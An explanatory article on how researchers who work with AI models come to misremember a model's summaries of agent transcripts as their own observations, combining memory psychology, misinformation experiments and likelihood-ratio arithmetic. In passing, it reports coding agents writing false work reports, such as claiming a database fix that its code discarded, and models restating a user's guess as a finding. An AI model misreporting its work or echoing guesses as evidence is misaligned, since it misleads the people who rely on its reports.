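# Evidence contamination in long conversations with AI models: mistaking a model's summaries for one's own observations

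## What evidence contamination is

Evidence contamination is a memory failure that can occur when someone does research with the help of an AI model. The person remembers a statement the model made, mistakes it for something he or she observed, and then uses it as an observation. Psychologists have studied the underlying mistake for decades. People often remember information well but are wrong about where they got it. The setting is recent. In a conversation that runs for hours or weeks, a researcher reads part of the evidence and learns about the rest from a model whose descriptions all sound equally certain.

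That setting is becoming common. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models are rapidly improving at work relevant to AI research and development. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and its researchers often run several agent sessions at once. People who delegate this much see less of the work directly because more of it reaches them as reports.

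### Forty transcripts

In this invented example, a researcher wants to know how an AI agent behaves when it repairs faults in software. She has 40 transcripts, each the full record of one run: the agent's messages, its commands, and their output. She reads 12 in full. A second AI model, her research assistant, has processed all 40, and over a week she discusses with it which runs failed, why run 31 took so long, and whether the agent seemed careful. The following Monday, without reopening anything, she writes in her draft: "In most runs the agent checked the file before editing it."

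That sentence could have entered her memory in several ways.

- She read it. The check appears in the transcripts she opened, and she remembers it from there.
- She read it, and the model then repeated it, perhaps several times over the week.
- Only the model supplied it, in describing runs she never opened, and it is true.
- Only the model supplied it, and it is false.
- She guessed it. On Wednesday she typed something like "it usually looks at the file first, doesn't it?", and the model restated her guess as a finding.

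The draft looks the same in every case, and her memory may feel the same too. That memory may also combine nine or ten runs she saw with a general claim the model provided.

Most of 40 runs means at least 21, and she read 12, so even if the agent checked the file in all 12, she has not observed what her sentence asserts. She could still infer it. Suppose she had drawn the 12 at random and found the check in every one. That would give her excellent grounds, because if the agent had checked in only 20 of the 40 runs, a random draw of 12 would produce that result about once in 44,000 tries. But those grounds include how she chose the 12 runs, and a person who only remembers "seeing it in the transcripts" has forgotten that.

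A model can return a user's guess as a finding without drawing on any transcript. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern "false confirmation", in which a user's intuition and a model's output agree and the user misreads the agreement as each confirming the other. The paper is conceptual and contains no data on how often this happens, but its logic is sound. If the model would have agreed with whatever the user suggested, its agreement is not evidence that the suggestion is right.

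It is also plausible that she left 28 transcripts unread. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who evaluate AI agents for a living may face hundreds or thousands of pages of agent activity. In one run it examines, an agent trying to produce a machine-learning paper generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and deployed subordinate agents 79 times. Evaluators already use models to help read such records, and *Transect* warns that tools of this kind risk "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

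### The terms

A *primary artifact* is the original record on which a claim rests, such as a log, transcript, dataset, measurement or paper. In the example, the 40 transcripts are the primary artifacts. A *model summary* is any statement by an AI model about what a primary artifact contains, whether in a formal report or a passing remark. "Yes, it nearly always looked first" is a model summary, and it is probably more dangerous than a formal report because nobody files it.

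*Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way. A *locator* points to the exact place in a primary artifact that supports the claim, such as "run 17, line 212". A claim can have provenance without a locator. For example, "The model told me on Wednesday, after processing runs 13 to 40" may be accurate provenance, but a reader who wanted to check the claim would have to search 28 transcripts.

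*Item memory* is remembering that one has met a piece of information before, and *source memory* is remembering where, when or from whom one got it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) measured both in 184 people who had produced ideas a week earlier, some unaided and some with a chatbot. Using a statistical model fitted to the answers, they estimated that people had an 86% chance of recognising an idea and, for ideas they recognised, a 39% chance of truly remembering whether the chatbot had helped. The participants had written down these ideas themselves rather than reading them as facts in a log, so the figures do not carry over to the researcher and her transcripts, but they do show that item memory can be good while source memory is poor.

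*Source misattribution* is assigning a remembered item to the wrong source. The source monitoring framework is the leading psychological account of how people decide where a memory came from.

*Gist memory* is memory for the general meaning of something, and *verbatim memory* is memory for its exact details. The researcher's sentence comes from gist memory. She remembers that the agent "checked first" in run 4 but not the command it typed, and she could have got that general meaning from either run 4 itself or a paragraph about it.

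The *misinformation effect* is an error in remembering an event or text, caused by misleading information encountered afterwards. Suppose a researcher reads the transcript of run 5, in which an agent edits a file without checking it first. Two days later, a model lists run 5 among the runs where the agent did check, and she comes to remember seeing the check. This is a case of evidence contamination, which also includes cases where she never opened the run or where the summary is accurate.

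When a conversation grows too long, software replaces the earlier part with a summary so that the model can continue. This is called *compaction*. By Friday, the model may be answering questions about Tuesday's transcripts from a summary of what it wrote on Tuesday, and that summary can introduce further errors.

Evidence contamination occurs when a person misremembers a model's statements as their own observations and then uses them as such. Misattribution alone is not enough. If the researcher misremembers where she learned about the file checks, but opens the transcripts and counts them before she writes, her evidence is not contaminated. She might also make the reverse error and remember something she read in run 8 as the model's remark. That is source misattribution too, but it would make her too cautious, whereas contamination makes her too confident.

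### What it is not

A convenient test for contamination is to ask the researcher how she knows something. If her evidence is contaminated, she will sincerely say that she saw it in the transcripts, when she only read the model's summary of them. With several other problems that arise in work with AI models, she would answer differently.

A researcher can believe a false model output and still remember correctly where it came from. Suppose a model's summary states that in run 27 the agent opened the configuration file before changing it, but the transcript of that run contains no such step. If the researcher repeats the claim and says she got it from the model, she is wrong about the run but right about her source, and anyone who doubts the claim knows where to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 false or unsupported claims by coding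 agents into four categories: misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated task success and faulty technical explanations. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's set-up, although its code discarded every command meant for the database. The study began from conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the fault, so it shows what kinds of error occur but not how often. Its "misattributed evidence" category covers what agents wrote, not what users later remembered.

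Models can also lose track of sources within a conversation. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model can tell words that a user supplied from words that it generated. A model that cannot may present its own invention as a fact that came from the user. This is the reverse of the human error, and each could reinforce the other. For example, if a model writes "as you observed, the agent checks first" when the researcher observed no such thing, it gives the researcher a false source for the claim.

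Knowingly relying on a model is also different from evidence contamination. Suppose the researcher is asked about run 31 and answers, "I haven't opened it. I'm going by what the model told me." Her reliance may be unwise if the model is poor at the task, or it may be entirely reasonable, like relying on a colleague who ran the experiment. Either way, she knows where the claim came from, so she can discount it as she sees fit and tell her readers to do the same. If she knows the claim came from the model and still writes "we observed", that is misrepresentation rather than a memory error.

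A researcher who has read run 9 but simply forgotten whether the agent checked the file knows that she can't remember, so she looks it up. It is more troubling if she remembers the claim clearly but has no idea where it came from. Her evidence isn't contaminated yet, as long as she admits to herself that she doesn't know the source. The trouble starts when she assumes the claim came from whichever source seems most likely, which may well be the transcripts if she has spent a week thinking about them.

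Finally, evidence contamination differs from unintended plagiarism, in which a person mistakes someone else's idea for their own. Suppose the researcher reads the model's suggestion that the agent checks files because its instructions mention version conflicts, and a month later she presents this as her own hypothesis. She has wrongly taken credit for the idea, but the evidence for it doesn't change, because she doesn't claim to have observed anything. If she instead remembered reading those instructions in a transcript, when she had only read the model's description of them, she would be mistaken about her evidence. The experiment by Zindulka and colleagues is closer to a test of unintended plagiarism than of contamination, because it asked participants to identify who had come up with an idea and who had worded it.

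### Why a true summary can still do harm

Contamination matters even when the model is right, because the researcher's confidence depends on what she thinks her evidence is. Suppose the agent did check the file in most runs. Her confidence in this will differ depending on whether she thinks she saw it herself or knows the model told her, and we can quantify that difference.

The tool for this is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. One takes the probability of getting that evidence if the first hypothesis is true and divides it by the probability of getting it if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless for choosing between them, since it was equally likely either way. To update, one multiplies the odds held beforehand by the ratio:

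odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The researcher is deciding whether her agent is careful or careless. A careful agent checks the file in 80% of runs, and a careless one in 20%. These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented. She starts with no preference, so her odds are 1:1, a probability of 50%. She then reads one transcript and sees that the agent checked the file. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, so her odds become 4:1 in favour of the careful agent, a probability of 80%.

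Now the model correctly summarises the same transcript for her. Her estimate should not change, because she already knows what the transcript contains, and an accurate summary of it would read the same whether the agent was careful or careless. The ratio of the summary is therefore 1. But if she later remembers the summary as another run that she looked at, she will multiply her odds by 4 a second time, giving 16:1, or 94%. The mistake is hard for her to notice because 16:1 would be correct for two different transcripts. Her arithmetic is right, but she has counted one observation too many. If she counts a further retelling the same way, she reaches 64:1, above 98%, even though everything she was told was true.

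The model's account does deserve some weight if she skimmed the transcript and might have misread it, because it serves as a second reading. It can make her more confident about what happened in that run, but she still has evidence from only one run.

The second mistake is to treat a claim she has only from the model as her own observation. Suppose she never opened run 22, and the model reports a check there. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the model reports checks that did not happen. If it reports a check in 90% of the runs that contain one and 45% of the runs that do not, a careful agent would produce a reported check with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.81, and a careless agent with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.54. The ratio is 1.5, so starting from even odds, the report justifies 60% confidence that the agent is careful. If she remembers the check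 as something she read, she will be 80% confident. The report may well be true, but her confidence is higher than the evidence justifies, and she is less likely to open the file at 80% than at 60%. If the model would have echoed her guess in any case, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50%, but remembering the guess as an observation would still raise her confidence to 80%.

Better models would largely solve the problem for claims that she has only from the model. If the model reported a check in only 5% of the runs without one, its report would carry a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 and justify 77% confidence, so mistaking it for an observation would barely affect her conclusion. Better models would not fix double counting, though. Even a perfect summary of a transcript that she has read adds no new evidence, and counting the same evidence twice still takes her from 80% to 94%.

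*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) provides partial evidence of how much real reports reveal about the underlying runs. It compares coding agents' closing messages with logs of their actions across 5,851 sessions by real developers. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the kinds of action taken recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Summaries are meant to leave things out, and omissions do not make them false. The agents were also describing their own work unprompted, whereas the researcher asks a second model specific questions. Still, if a report mentions so few actions, the absence of a file check from it is almost no evidence that the check did not happen, and a reader who treats the report as a full record will know little about the run.

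Contamination also makes errors harder to correct, which the arithmetic leaves out. Suppose that on Friday the researcher discovers that the model had received only the first half of each transcript. If she knows which of her beliefs came from the model, she can withdraw them and start again. If she remembers them as things she saw, she will keep them, and may even cite them as evidence that the model was right. Such faults are often discovered late. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents used to analyse AI behaviour may parse data wrongly or pick out favourable examples, and that the finished output does not show this.

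### The missing study

Nobody appears to have tested the whole failure directly. A proper test would have working researchers read some primary artifacts themselves and have a model describe others to them over several days. It would then measure which of the model's statements the researchers believed they had observed, and whether those beliefs changed their conclusions. Both measurements are needed, because a misattributed detail does no damage if no conclusion depends on it. Existing work is not very close to such a test. Zindulka and colleagues remark that little is known about source memory even for material that people create together with an AI, and their participants had no evidence to weigh and no finding to defend. Anyone judging how common or serious evidence contamination is must therefore rely on research about its parts, and infer that the parts combine in a researcher's week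 as they do in the example.

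## Theories of how people attribute memories to sources

Psychologists have closely studied one part of evidence contamination, how people judge where a memory came from. The researcher with 40 transcripts makes this judgement, usually without noticing, whenever she writes "the agent checked the file". Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out the source monitoring framework to explain these judgements. Two other ideas fill gaps in this framework. Fuzzy-trace theory explains why people forget the details of a log before its meaning, and the fluency account explains why a claim can feel familiar for reasons unrelated to having observed it.

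### Memories without labels

According to the framework, memories have no labels giving their sources, so people work out the source from whatever else comes to mind. *Monitoring what is real* groups these clues into four kinds: context, such as time and place; sensory detail, such as colour or pitch; meaning and emotion; and traces of one's own thinking, which psychologists call cognitive operations. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

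The framework grew out of work by Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye, who in 1981 introduced the term *reality monitoring* for distinguishing memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the effort of imagining. A person might judge where a memory came from by weighing these clues together or by comparing it with earlier memories of known origin.

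These differences are only averages. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia article, also called *Source Monitoring*, notes that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. A process that usually identifies the right source will therefore sometimes identify the wrong one, even when it is working normally. Brain imaging partly supports this. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, describe an experiment in which true and false memories of where something had appeared produced similar activity in the parahippocampal cortex, a region involved in remembering context. In another experiment they describe, the hippocampus, which helps bind the parts of an event together, was more active when people got the source right. Correct and incorrect source memories may therefore differ in the brain, but the person remembering can't inspect that difference.

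The researcher uses reality monitoring to separate what she read from what she guessed, which means telling an outside source from her own mind. She also has to separate a transcript from the model's account of it. Sensory detail helps her much less with this task because both sources are outside her and both are text.

People usually judge the source of a memory quickly. Johnson and Mitchell write that such rough judgements are good enough for most everyday remembering, and that people take more care when a mistake would be serious. More careful judgements draw on other knowledge. For example, someone may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that night and reject the memory.

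### One claim, step by step

Suppose the model told the researcher on Wednesday that the agent in run 22 checked the configuration file before changing it. She never opened run 22. On Monday she wants an example for her draft. Under the framework, a sequence like this could follow.

1. The claim comes to mind and she recognises it. Her item memory is accurate, since she has met the claim before.
2. Other details come with it, such as a file name, text on a screen and the feeling of a long week spent on these runs. She has no memory of scrolling through run 22, but she doesn't notice the gap.
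3. She compares what she has with what a memory of reading a transcript is usually like, and it matches well enough.
4. Details that point to the model might also come to mind, such as the question she typed or the odd phrasing of the answer. If they do, she will probably get the source right.
5. If they don't, she guesses. People often choose whichever source best suits the content. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. File checks happen in transcripts, so "I read it in the transcript" is a natural guess.
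6. She writes, "In run 22, for example, the agent checked first."

The whole sequence may take a second or two. If a colleague asks whether she is sure, she may remember that she read only the first 12 runs and so can't have seen this in run 22. Careful thought works here, as it does with Frank, because she knows a separate fact that rules the memory out. She has no such fact for run 4, which she both read and discussed with the model. A list of the runs she opened also doesn't show where she got the idea that the agent checked "in most runs", though she might notice that she couldn't have learned that from any single transcript.

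The match at step 3 can be good because some of the details are borrowed. In what Mitchell and MacPherson call *context borrowing*, a person thinking about one event unintentionally recalls features of a similar event that they really experienced, and the mixture makes a rich and convincing false memory. The file name and the on-screen text that the researcher remembers may come from run 4. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled one they really had seen, and that errors rose with the number of seen objects it resembled. If transcripts work like objects, the 12 runs the researcher read in full can supply real details for false memories of the 28 she didn't read, and someone who had opened no transcripts at all could hardly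 make the same mistake.

But guessing doesn't always mislead her. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* describes a second habit, *probability matching*, in which people who can't remember a source guess in proportion to how often each source supplied that kind of item. If she learned of 12 file checks by reading and 28 from the model, guessing this way would lead her to credit the model in 70% of her guesses. Whether her guesses contaminate her evidence depends on which habit is stronger, which the theory doesn't specify.

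### Meaning and exact detail

Judging the source of a memory depends on detail, which fades over time. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store a verbatim memory and a gist memory of an experience at the same time. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023) write in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* that verbatim memory fades faster, so people rely more on gist as time passes. False memories then become more likely, because many things that never happened fit the gist.

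The details that would help the researcher identify the source are mostly verbatim. A transcript contains commands, timestamps and clumsy output, while a model's summary is written in sentences. Both can have the same gist, that the agent checked first. Once she forgets the exact form of what she read, she has lost most of the details that distinguish reading the transcript from reading a summary of it.

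While verbatim memory lasts, it can protect her through what researchers call *recollection rejection*. If she clearly remembers that run 5 opened with an edit command, she can reject the model's claim that the agent checked the file first. *Context and target recollection for words and pictures in young adults* describes the opposite process, *phantom recollection*, as an illusion, based on strong gist, that something new was certainly there before. It occurs in a standard experiment in which people hear "candy", "sugar", "chocolate" and similar words, and later remember hearing "sweet", which was not on the list. Pérez-Mata and Diges (2024), in *False memories in forensic psychology*, report that people can even say whether a male or a female voice spoke the missing word. A person can therefore recall a detail about a memory's source and still be wrong about the source.

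Pérez-Mata and Diges note that fuzzy-trace theory has trouble explaining how someone can come to remember a wholly false event, because there is no earlier gist for the event to attach to. That matters little here, since file checks in a set of coding runs fit the gist of the researcher's week. The speed at which false memories form is a more serious problem for the theory. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, a systematic review of the word-list experiments, reports that false memories of the missing word develop rapidly, even within one session, when verbatim memory should still be strong enough for people to reject the word. Fading verbatim memory therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a researcher who writes up her notes the same afternoon may still misremember what she saw.

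### Ease and familiarity

The fluency account, which the psychologist Larry Jacoby did much to develop, concerns the feeling of having encountered something before. Previous experience makes a thing easier to read, understand or recall, so people take ease as a sign of previous experience. But a statement may also be easy to take in because it is clearly written or because the reader expected it.

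Text from language models is usually clear. Zindulka and colleagues argue that it may therefore give people a particularly strong illusion that they wrote it themselves, since people can misread ease as a sign that an idea was their own. Their argument is theoretical and concerns authorship, so it applies less directly to evidence. The researcher may take ease as a sign that she knows the agent checks its files, but she can't tell from it how she knows. While reading, she might even be able to use ease to identify the model as the source, because raw logs are tiresome to read and a claim that was easy to take in probably didn't come from one. By Monday, however, she is judging how readily the claim comes to mind, and after a week of discussion it comes readily whatever its source. The fluency account thus explains why she doesn't doubt the claim, but explaining why she thinks she saw it in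 a transcript also requires borrowed details or a guess.

### Whether the summary changes the original memory

The researcher had no memory of her own from run 22 that could be damaged, but she had read the transcript of run 5, in which the agent edits the file without checking. Two days later, the model listed run 5 among the runs with a check. Psychologists argued through the 1980s about what happens to an original memory when a person is later given information that contradicts it.

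In their standard experiment, people saw a series of slides that included, for example, a man with a hammer. Some participants then read a misleading reference to a screwdriver. When asked to choose between the two tools, misled participants often chose the screwdriver. One explanation was *destructive updating*, in which the new information overwrites the old. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) recall that this idea bothered people because textbooks taught that stored memories are permanent. A milder explanation was that the old memory survives but the person can no longer retrieve it.

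In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the experiments supported neither. Some participants may never have noticed the hammer, and so picked the tool they had read about. Others may have remembered both tools but trusted the experimenter over their own memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test so that participants chose between the hammer and a tool nobody had mentioned, such as a wrench. Misled participants did as well as those who had not been misled, so McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that the misleading text had left the original memory intact.

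The change matters because misleading text can lower scores on the original test without changing anyone's memory. Suppose, for example, that 40% of people remember the hammer and the rest have no idea. Without misleading text, half of the rest guess correctly, so 70% choose the hammer. If the misleading text leads everyone who has no idea to choose the screwdriver, only 40% choose the hammer. On the modified test, both groups score 70%.

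The modified test is not very sensitive to real memory loss. Using the same numbers, suppose the misleading text destroys the memory in a quarter of those who had it, leaving 30% who remember the hammer. Half of the other 70% guess correctly, so the group scores 65%, only five points lower than if no memories had been destroyed. A small experiment could easily miss that difference.

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) made this objection in *The Fate of Memory* and reported a more sensitive test. In an experiment by William Benzing, participants divided 100 points among four tools according to how sure they were of each. Someone fairly confident of the hammer might give it 70 points and the others 10 each, while someone with no idea would give each tool 25. Misled participants did worse even when the screwdriver was not among the options, but the difference was much smaller than on the original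 kind of test. This gave both sides some support, since much of the misinformation effect, but not all of it, seemed to come from people who had never stored the original detail. Benzing's experiment was an undergraduate thesis, so it is weak evidence for settling the dispute.

Loftus and colleagues also pointed to memories that fall between the two sources. In experiments Loftus published in 1977, people saw a green car drive past an accident and later read that it was blue. Asked to pick its colour from 30 strips, some chose a bluish green. A test that offers only two options, such as a hammer and a wrench, can't detect such a blend. McCloskey and Zaragoza suggested that these people might remember both colours and deliberately split the difference. Loftus and colleagues replied that people hold to their blended memories with great conviction. That is a fair answer, but they concede that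 it doesn't show the brain stores the blend as one memory, since a person might retrieve two memories and combine them on the spot. They also concede that nobody can rule out an intact original that the person will never retrieve, so it may never be possible to tell from people's reports whether the original memory was overwritten or is only inaccessible.

The source monitoring framework adds the possibility that both memories survive and the person mistakes the suggested one for part of the event. Otgaar and colleagues call the framework one of the most popular explanations of how suggestion produces false memories. The accounts differ on what the researcher could still recover from her memory of run 5.

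| Account | Her memory of run 5 | Can she recover what she saw without the transcript? |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | The model's claim has replaced it | No |
| Blocked access | It survives, but she can't reach it | Perhaps, with the right reminder |
| Misattribution | It survives, and she takes the model's claim for something she read | Often, if she considers where each memory came from |
| Never stored | She skimmed past the missing check | No |
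| Deference | She remembers both versions and believes the model | Yes, if someone asks what she saw instead of what happened |

Reopening the transcript would correct her under any of these accounts, whereas an eyewitness can't go back and watch the event again. But she has to suspect a problem first, and she has little reason to if she feels that she remembers run 5.

"Merging" fits the bluish-green car, at least as a description of what people report. It also fits the researcher's sentence about "most runs" if that sentence combines the nine or ten transcripts she read with a general claim from the model. It fits run 5 poorly because the agent either checked first or didn't, and it doesn't fit run 22 because she had no memory of her own to merge with the model's claim. "Source misattribution" is a safer term for most cases of contamination because it doesn't imply anything about what happened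 to the stored memories.

### What a long conversation does to the clues

A clue is useful only if it is more common with one source than with another, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more common it is. Suppose the researcher remembers seeing a claim as text on a screen. If she read the transcripts on a screen and heard most of the model's answers through a speaker, 80% of her transcript memories and 20% of her model memories might include on-screen text. The ratio is 4, so starting from even odds she can be 80% sure that the claim came from a transcript. If she reads both in one window, the figure might be 80% for each. The ratio is then 1, and remembering text on a screen doesn't help her identify the source. The framework's literature doesn't state this as a formula, but Johnson and Mitchell make the same point in words, writing that errors increase as sources become more alike.

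A long conversation with a model makes the sources of a user's memories alike in several ways. When the model quotes five lines of run 17, they appear between two of its own paragraphs, perhaps in the same typeface, and the user reads them all in the same chair in the same week. *Memory of Fictional Information* gives the example of someone who traces a piece of information to a novel by remembering the room or armchair where they read it. That method can't help the user separate the quoted lines from the model's paragraphs, because she read both in the same place.

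Wording is normally a good clue to a claim's source too, but a model often picks up the user's vocabulary. If the researcher calls the file check "looking before it leaps", the model may start using the phrase too, and by Friday the wording no longer shows whose claim it was. Experiments on imagined speech suggest that such similarity can make sources harder to tell apart. People who imagined words in another person's voice later had more trouble distinguishing them from words that person had spoken than people who imagined the words in their own voice.

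The researcher also mentally adds to the model's summaries. When she reads that the agent checked the file, she may picture the command and its output and infer that the agent was careful. Similarly, in a 1973 experiment described by Johnson and Mitchell, people who heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remembered hearing that he broke it. Picturing an event may cause more memory errors than inferring one. Henkel, Franklin and Johnson (2000), in *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events*, found that people were more likely to falsely remember seeing an event if they had both heard it and imagined seeing it than if they had done only one. The researcher reads a description instead of hearing a sound, but in both cases a real experience supports an imagined one.

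Attention matters too. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that poor attention while learning can harm source memory more than it harms recognition. On Wednesday, she is trying to find out whether the agent is careful and isn't interested in where each sentence came from.

Some features of conversation should help her remember what came from the model. Asking a question, disagreeing with the answer or laughing at a silly mistake all leave memories that reading a log doesn't. If she remembers arguing with the model about why run 31 took so long, she knows the explanation came from the model.

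### Four predictions

The following predictions are inferences from theories that rest largely on experiments with words, pictures and staged events. None of these theories was designed to explain a week of research with a language model.

The safest of the four predictions is that researchers will remember what a claim said for longer than they remember where they got it. Recognising a claim requires only its gist or a sense of familiarity, while identifying its source requires details that fade sooner and that they may never have noticed. Zindulka and colleagues' estimates for week-old ideas fit this prediction, though their participants were remembering who had helped them, not what they had observed. The prediction would be wrong if researchers forgot the model's claims about as fast as they forgot that the model had made them.

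A researcher who elaborates on a model's claim should be worse at attributing it later, because elaboration makes the claim easier to remember and adds the sensory detail that people associate with observation. Zindulka and colleagues cite older work by Joshua Landau and Richard Marsh, in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying out an experimenter's material, and later misattributed a large share of it. According to reality monitoring theory, though, hard thinking leaves traces that help people recognise a memory as something they thought rather than observed. The prediction is therefore strongest for elaboration that takes little effort, such as idly picturing the agent checking its files. Spending an hour working out why it does so might protect the researcher.

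Confidence should be a poor guide to whether someone has the source of a memory right, because borrowed detail and repetition can make a memory vivid and easy to recall, which makes the person confident. Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the Unreal*, quote a person who, after a suggestion under hypnosis, remembered being woken by loud noises and was "pretty damned certain" of having heard them. Conversely, Mitchell and MacPherson describe patients with damage to both parietal lobes who identified sources as accurately as other people but felt less sure. False memories do contain less sensory detail on average, according to Johnson and Mitchell, so confidence may still be of some use. But an average difference may not help someone judge one particular memory, and Pérez-Mata and Diges report that neither confidence ratings nor response times have reliably separated true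 memories from suggested ones in misinformation experiments.

Finally, talking with a model should cause more source confusion than reading a summary with the same content. In conversation the researcher meets claims repeatedly, hears them in her own words and adds to them, whereas a report arrives once, with a title and a date. This is the least certain prediction, because conversation also gives her the most distinctive clues to where a claim came from. A fair test would present the same false claims equally often in both forms, so that repetition couldn't explain any difference. The result might still depend on the kind of conversation. For example, if she challenged the model about run 22 and it admitted that it had never opened the file, she would probably remember the source of that claim for months.

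## Memory experiments with human sources: the effects of delay, repetition and warnings

For about fifty years, psychologists have tested how false information affects people's memory of things they saw. In most of these experiments, as in the one with the hammer and the screwdriver, people see an event, get a misleading account of it and then take a memory test. For the researcher with 40 transcripts, the event is a run she read, the account is the model's summary of it, and the test is writing her draft on Monday.

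*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others), covers 480 studies and 59,079 participants. On average, misleading information lowered accuracy by 0.735 standard deviations, so a typical misled person did worse than about 77% of people in the comparison groups. But the results vary widely. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the variance the meta-analysis reports, misleading information would do no harm in roughly a fifth of cases. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one situation, and knowing what makes the effect larger or smaller helps more.

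### Delay before the misinformation

In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (1978), Loftus, Miller and Burns showed 195 students 30 slides of a car accident, each for about three seconds. One slide showed a red Datsun at either a stop sign or a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned the sign in passing and, for about half of them, named the wrong one. After a 20-minute break, they had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Of those who had read the correct name, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those who had read the wrong one.

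In a larger experiment in the same paper, 648 students answered the questions either straight after the slides or just before the test, which came up to a week later. Among the misled students who didn't take the test at once, 46% of those questioned straight after the slides chose the right slide, compared with 31.5% of those questioned just before the test.

Loftus (2005), in *Planting misinformation in the human mind*, explains this with a principle called *discrepancy detection*. People are more likely to change what they remember if they don't immediately notice that new information contradicts it, and they are less likely to notice once their memory has faded. Among students who read nothing about the sign, up to 87% were right immediately after the slides, but within two days they were only guessing.

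However, the students who were misled late had also read the false information most recently, so it may have affected them more because it was fresh. Loftus, Miller and Burns acknowledge that a better design would have varied the two intervals separately, but it would have needed nearly three times as many students. They also cite a 1977 study by Dooling and Christiaansen in which early misinformation did more damage. The misinformation there was the name of a famous person the participants already knew a lot about. A researcher also knows a lot about her own project, so she may not be most at risk when a model's summary arrives late.

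The sign was a minor detail that students saw for three seconds. If the researcher studied run 5 closely, she should remember it for longer than two days, though she might not remember a command she scrolled past for that long.

In another of the 1978 experiments, eighty people saw slides of a different accident and then read a description of it, supposedly written by someone who had much more time to look at the slides. When the description got an object wrong, such as a shovel where there had been skis, people later chose the right slide 55.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% when it didn't mention the object. This experiment is closer to the researcher's situation because her model has also processed more of the evidence than she has, which gives her a reason to trust it over her own memory.

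Some of the effect comes from this kind of trust, or from a wish to give the expected answer. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (*The misinformation effect*, 2026) repeated the timing experiment's basic design online, using a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again did worse. When the test had four options and participants bet points on their answers, the effect was smaller but did not disappear.

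Wiechert and colleagues also put the misleading version before the original, and found no misinformation effect. If that result holds up, it is safer for a researcher to read a model's summary of a run before the transcript than after it. They warn against drawing firm conclusions about memory from this experiment, because the order itself may have caused the result. That caveat matters less to someone who only wants to know which to read first, but the result still comes from a single experiment about one road sign.

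### Delay before the test

A second interval is the time between the misinformation and the memory test. Loftus describes a 1998 study by Philip Higham in which people said whether a suggested detail had been in the event, in the misleading account, in both or in neither. Overall, 22% of answers were "both" and 17% were "event only". People were less likely to answer "event only" when the test came soon after the misinformation, presumably because they still remembered reading the misinformation.

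Both answers are errors, but the second is more dangerous. If the researcher thinks she saw the file check in run 22 and also remembers the model mentioning it, she at least has a reason to wonder which came first. She has no such reason if she has forgotten that the model mentioned it.

Delay can also weaken misinformation. In *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details*, 46 people saw pictures and received false details about them. Those tested immediately accepted 53% of the false details, compared with 13% of details that nobody had suggested. Those tested later accepted 33% and 28%, a difference too small to show a reliable effect in a group of 24. Loftus, Miller and Burns found a similar pattern among students they misled straight after the slides. These students did much worse than chance on an immediate test but were close to chance after a week, when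 they had apparently forgotten both the sign and the false information about it.

### Sources discredited afterwards

In the *sleeper effect*, a message from a discredited source becomes more persuasive over time. The usual explanation is that people remember the message but stop connecting it with the reason to doubt it. This would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on remembering that a model was unreliable.

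But the sleeper effect is hard to produce. In *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (1988), Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues called it "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate" before running 16 experiments. In 2004 Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled the available studies and found that the message has to be persuasive on its own, and the reason for doubt has to be strong enough to suppress the message's influence at first. They also found that the effect is stronger when the reason for doubt comes after the message.

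The researcher knows from the start that she is talking to a model. Her general doubts about models therefore come before its claims, so the last condition isn't met and the sleeper effect should be weak. But if she discovers on Friday that the model had received only half of each transcript, this new reason for doubt comes after a week of plausible claims. She may discount them all on Friday and find some convincing again in the spring.

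A 1998 experiment by Underwood and Pezdek connects the sleeper effect to false memories. They gave people misleading information from a source with either high or low credibility. After ten minutes, the more credible source had misled people more, but after a month the two sources had about the same influence.

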